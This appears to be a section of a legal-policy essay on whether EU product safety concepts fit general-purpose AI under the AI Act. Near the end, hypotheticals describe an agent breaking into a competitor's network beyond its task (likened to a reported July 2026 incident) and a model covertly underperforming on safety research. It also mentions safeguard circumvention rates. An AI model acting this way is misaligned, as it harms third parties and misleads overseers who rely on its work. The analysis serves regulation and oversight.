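The likelihood of harm is much harder to estimate. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI as being at a very early stage. Testing alone cannot easily provide a reliable estimate. If a model completes 3 million independent trials without a dangerous failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, because 0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05. That conclusion holds only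 if the trials resemble real use, including attempts by people searching for weaknesses, who do not behave like a random sample of users.

The legal definition does not require a precise probability, and the precautionary principle lets authorities act on good evidence of danger without one. But a developer that must show that a catastrophic risk is low cannot rely on a guessed probability.

### Harms from many systems

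*The European Union AI Act*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that product safety regulation works for products with a single purpose. It adds that nobody can assess systemic risk by looking at one model, because models interact with platforms and other software.

Suppose the booking systems for trains, flights and ferries each fail on 1 day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day once in a billion days on average. If all three run on the same model and every failure comes from a fault in it, they will fail together on 1 day in 1,000. Engineers call this a common mode failure. An assessor who looks at each system separately will see the same failure rate in both cases. McDermid and colleagues want national AI regulators to watch for such risks across sectors, while existing regulators deal with the risks in their own sectors.

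Product law gives assessors some room to look beyond a single product. The General Product Safety Regulation requires them to consider how products affect one another, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach. Someone assessing the model behind all three booking systems could therefore identify the shared fault.

That reply is weaker when many companies' models each contribute a little to the harm, as when false articles gradually erode trust in the news. Each provider can truthfully say that its own share is small. EU law handles a similar problem, air pollution, by limiting what each car emits and also setting limits on the concentration of pollutants in the air, which public authorities must meet. AI has no equivalent of the second kind of limit. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) suggests that the cloud platforms that host many models could be key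 to monitoring risks, although the AI Act barely deals with them. Lawmakers could give these platforms monitoring duties without changing what "safe" means for a single product.

### Harm that a recall cannot stop

Where a product's first failure can kill, as with a lift, a recall comes too late, so product law relies on checks before use. McDermid and colleagues note that these checks are generally more independent when the potential for harm is greater. On this view, irreversible harm calls for stronger evidence before release, and the existing definition of safety allows authorities to demand it.

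But those checks work well partly because engineers have learned from earlier accidents. Aviation investigators have studied crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people, and manufacturers have changed their designs in response. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone learned from it. With downloadable models, a developer that learns from a small accident also cannot correct the copies that other people hold. For these risks, the premise about corrective action is largely right, and developers would need a level of assurance that other industries reached only after many accidents.

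### The case for a separate regime

Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in 2023 that the draft AI Act offered two bad options for classifying general-purpose AI. If a model became high-risk only when a customer used it in a high-risk area, the duties would start too late, and a provider could escape them by excluding such uses in its instructions. If every such model counted as high-risk, the law would overregulate. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category. Its providers would have to monitor systemic risks, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. They also wanted regulators to examine whether the contracts between providers and users are fair.

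Lawmakers adopted part of this idea in Chapter V, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as a departure from the Act's product safety core. The new chapter also left gaps. Boine points out that many office assistants and AI companions are not on the high-risk list and run on models below the computing threshold for systemic risk. CERRE adds that AI agents don't fit neatly into the categories of high-risk systems or general-purpose models, because much of their risk depends on how people deploy them. Because Chapter V was designed around one generation of technology, it could become outdated as quickly as the product safety rules it was meant to supplement.

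A separate regime also does not remove the problem of self-assessment. Boine and Rolnick fear that a company that reports serious risks will reach the market later than a rival that reports fewer risks for a similar model. Product safety law already partly addresses this problem through notified bodies. Boine and Rolnick also keep the central principle of product safety law, since they think companies should prove these systems safe before releasing them.

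### The case for stretching the existing concepts

Nannini and colleagues come closest to the view that existing concepts are sufficient, at least for agents, arguing that the AI Act already addresses their distinctive features in principle. They advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

Such an inventory gives an agent the bounded use that a model alone lacks. If a shop's agent can only read orders and issue refunds of up to €50, an assessor can examine those powers one at a time, however versatile the underlying model is. This is harder for the model's developer, which does not know what powers other companies will give their agents. An inventory also does not help when an agent's behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

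### Khlaaf's objection to calling a model safe

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that the Act aims to ensure these models are "safe and trustworthy". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks nobody can assess whether a model is safe in general. Khlaaf and West (2025) make this argument about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, but most of it applies to civilian models too.

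In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no standard test covers every kind of vehicle. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies have kept the word "safety" but replaced this analysis with tests of general capabilities. A model that solves puzzles well may still fail in a hospital. Gstrein and colleagues mention a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but much less well in similar scans from another.

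Khlaaf and West also object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a far lower design target. Frontier developers rarely justify their limits in such terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% both for consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance and for justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

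Engineers grade protective systems by Safety Integrity Levels. A system at the lowest level may fail at most 1 time in 10 when needed, and a system at the highest level at most 1 time in 10,000. McDermid and colleagues observed in early 2025 that in some tests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. A safeguard that fails 20% of the time does not meet even the lowest level. McDermid and colleagues add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context, which AI companies' frameworks mostly omit.

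One reply to Khlaaf and West is that a criminal who misuses a model chooses the context in which it is used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that risk often stems from capability itself, because people can use the same model for good or harm. McDermid and colleagues consider analysis in context essential but think that some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, need an assessment that does not depend on any one application. Khlaaf and West respond that misuse is an old problem and that capability tests do not identify specific hazards, although they accept that combining these tests with systematic safety analysis can be useful.

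These positions are easier to reconcile if a company replaces "our model is safe" with a narrower claim. For example, it could claim that anonymous users of its chat service cannot get significant help with making a nerve agent while its filters are running. This claim specifies the users, the setting and the harm, so a tester can try to disprove it. The company cannot make the same claim about downloadable weights, because users can remove the filters. Khlaaf's objection applies most strongly to open models and to companies that call their models safe without further detail.

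### Safety in use and inherent danger

Some laws control a thing because of what it is. They include international conventions on nuclear material and chemical weapons, American rules on pathogens, and an EU regulation on ingredients for explosives.

| Law | Example of what triggers it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 2 kg or more of unirradiated plutonium | The strictest level of guarding |
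| Chemical Weapons Convention | A chemical on its Schedule 1, such as sarin | At most one tonne in total per country, for a few permitted purposes |
| US select agent rules | A listed pathogen, such as the Ebola virus | Registration of laboratories and security checks on staff |
| Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 | Nitric acid at a concentration above 3% | No supply to the public, except under limited licences |

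These laws make some allowance for how a material is used. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, permits small amounts of listed chemicals for medical research. But the controls apply to anyone who has the material, so a laboratory cannot avoid them by declaring a harmless purpose.

Capability thresholds, like these laws, are triggered by what something can do, not by its intended use. They are the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, and Chapter V also starts from capabilities. A model that can carry out cyberattacks keeps that ability even if its developer's terms of service forbid them, just as labelling plutonium "for research only" does not make it less dangerous. Both kinds of rule also require the holder to prevent theft.

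Frontier models are harder to measure and track than plutonium. Two kilograms of plutonium is the same amount in every laboratory, but a model's measured capability depends on the tester's skill and can rise after release if someone connects the model to better tools. Inspectors can check for missing plutonium by counting containers, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The legal controls also differ, since a laboratory needs permission to hold the most dangerous pathogens, while an EU developer needs none to train a frontier model. One reason for caution about requiring permission is that millions of people use these models for harmless everyday work, which is not true of plutonium.

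A capability is also not the same as a risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that nuclear regulators use limits on risk to help decide which safety measures are adequate, and proposes a similar method for AI. A developer would first define the highest acceptable risk, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. Such thresholds combine both traditions. A property of the model triggers the duties, as with plutonium, but the developer must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as under product safety law.

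### A model that helps a novice towards a biological weapon

Suppose a chatbot gives someone without scientific training enough help that they could build a biological weapon. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers this case well, because AI companies have warned of the danger for years and the AI Act's definition of the term does not exclude crimes.

A model's intended purpose is of little help in addressing these risks, because every company forbids harmful use and the ban does not change what the model can do. Even a narrow purpose would not solve the problem. Boine describes researchers who took an open-source program for discovering medicines, reversed how it treated toxicity, and obtained 40,000 possible chemical weapons.

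The concept of risk still applies, but any estimate of it depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose 10 people a year would attempt an attack, and the model's help would give each a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. If society accepts at most 1 in 10,000, the safeguards must stop nine out of ten attackers. Stopping nine out of ten prompts would not be enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If 100 people a year would attempt an attack, the safeguards must stop 99 out of 100. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and no public authority has set the acceptable level of risk.

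Recall fails completely if the model's weights are downloadable. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can block further help but cannot take back what the novice has already learned.

### An agent that attacks outside computers unprompted

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's network to get them. OpenAI's agents took comparable action against Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

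Misuse describes this case poorly. The user made a reasonable request, and Article 3(13) covers misuse that results from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A lawyer could call the break-in an interaction with another system, but the danger came from the agent. It is also hard to call the attack a malfunction if the agent learned in training to reach its goal by any means that worked.

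Engineers have a better concept for this, called the safety of the intended function, which concerns whether a system is safe when it operates as designed. Carmakers developed it most fully, because an automated car can be dangerous even if no part has failed. The first steps of Article 9 of the AI Act also cover risks that arise when people use a high-risk system for its intended purpose. So the provider of a high-risk agent could not dismiss the attack as somebody else's misuse, and after July 2026 no developer can easily call it unforeseeable.

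Risk reduction also works fairly well here. Nannini and colleagues recommend using controls outside the model to limit an agent's privileges. An agent with no connection to outside networks cannot attack them, whatever plan it produces, provided the barrier has no flaw. Placing on the market is the concept most likely to fail, because a developer can run the agent internally without supplying it to anyone. Corrective action is only a partial remedy, because the company can shut down the agent but cannot make the competitor's data secret again.

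### A model that covertly does worse work on safety research

Suppose a company uses a model for AI safety research, and the model covertly does worse work there than elsewhere. On matched coding tasks, it completes 10% of the graded items when the researchers present the work as safety research and 16% when they present it as capabilities research. It refuses none of the tasks, so the researchers have no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

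The concept of harm is hard to apply here because poor research injures nobody directly, and a product that works badly is not dangerous for that reason alone. Poor research becomes dangerous if the company relies on it to decide whether its next model is safe. A faulty instrument for finding cracks in aircraft wings is dangerous in the same indirect way. But the research model is not a component of the model it helps to test, so the AI Act's definition of a safety component does not cover it. If the work stays inside the company, the Act's market-based duties may not apply either.

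Conformity assessment has a different weakness, because assessors infer how a product will behave in use from how it behaves in a test. An assessor who used only the capabilities version of these tasks would record 16% and have no reason to expect 10% elsewhere. Even an assessor who suspected a gap of this size would need about 500 graded items in each version for an 80% chance of detecting it, so a few spot checks would probably miss it.

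The principle that the maker must show its product is safe applies better to frontier models. A developer that knows its model may covertly underperform cannot treat that model's research as sufficient evidence of the next model's safety. It could have human researchers repeat a sample of the work, which is slow, or use a different AI model. But McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, which makes the second option less independent than it seems.
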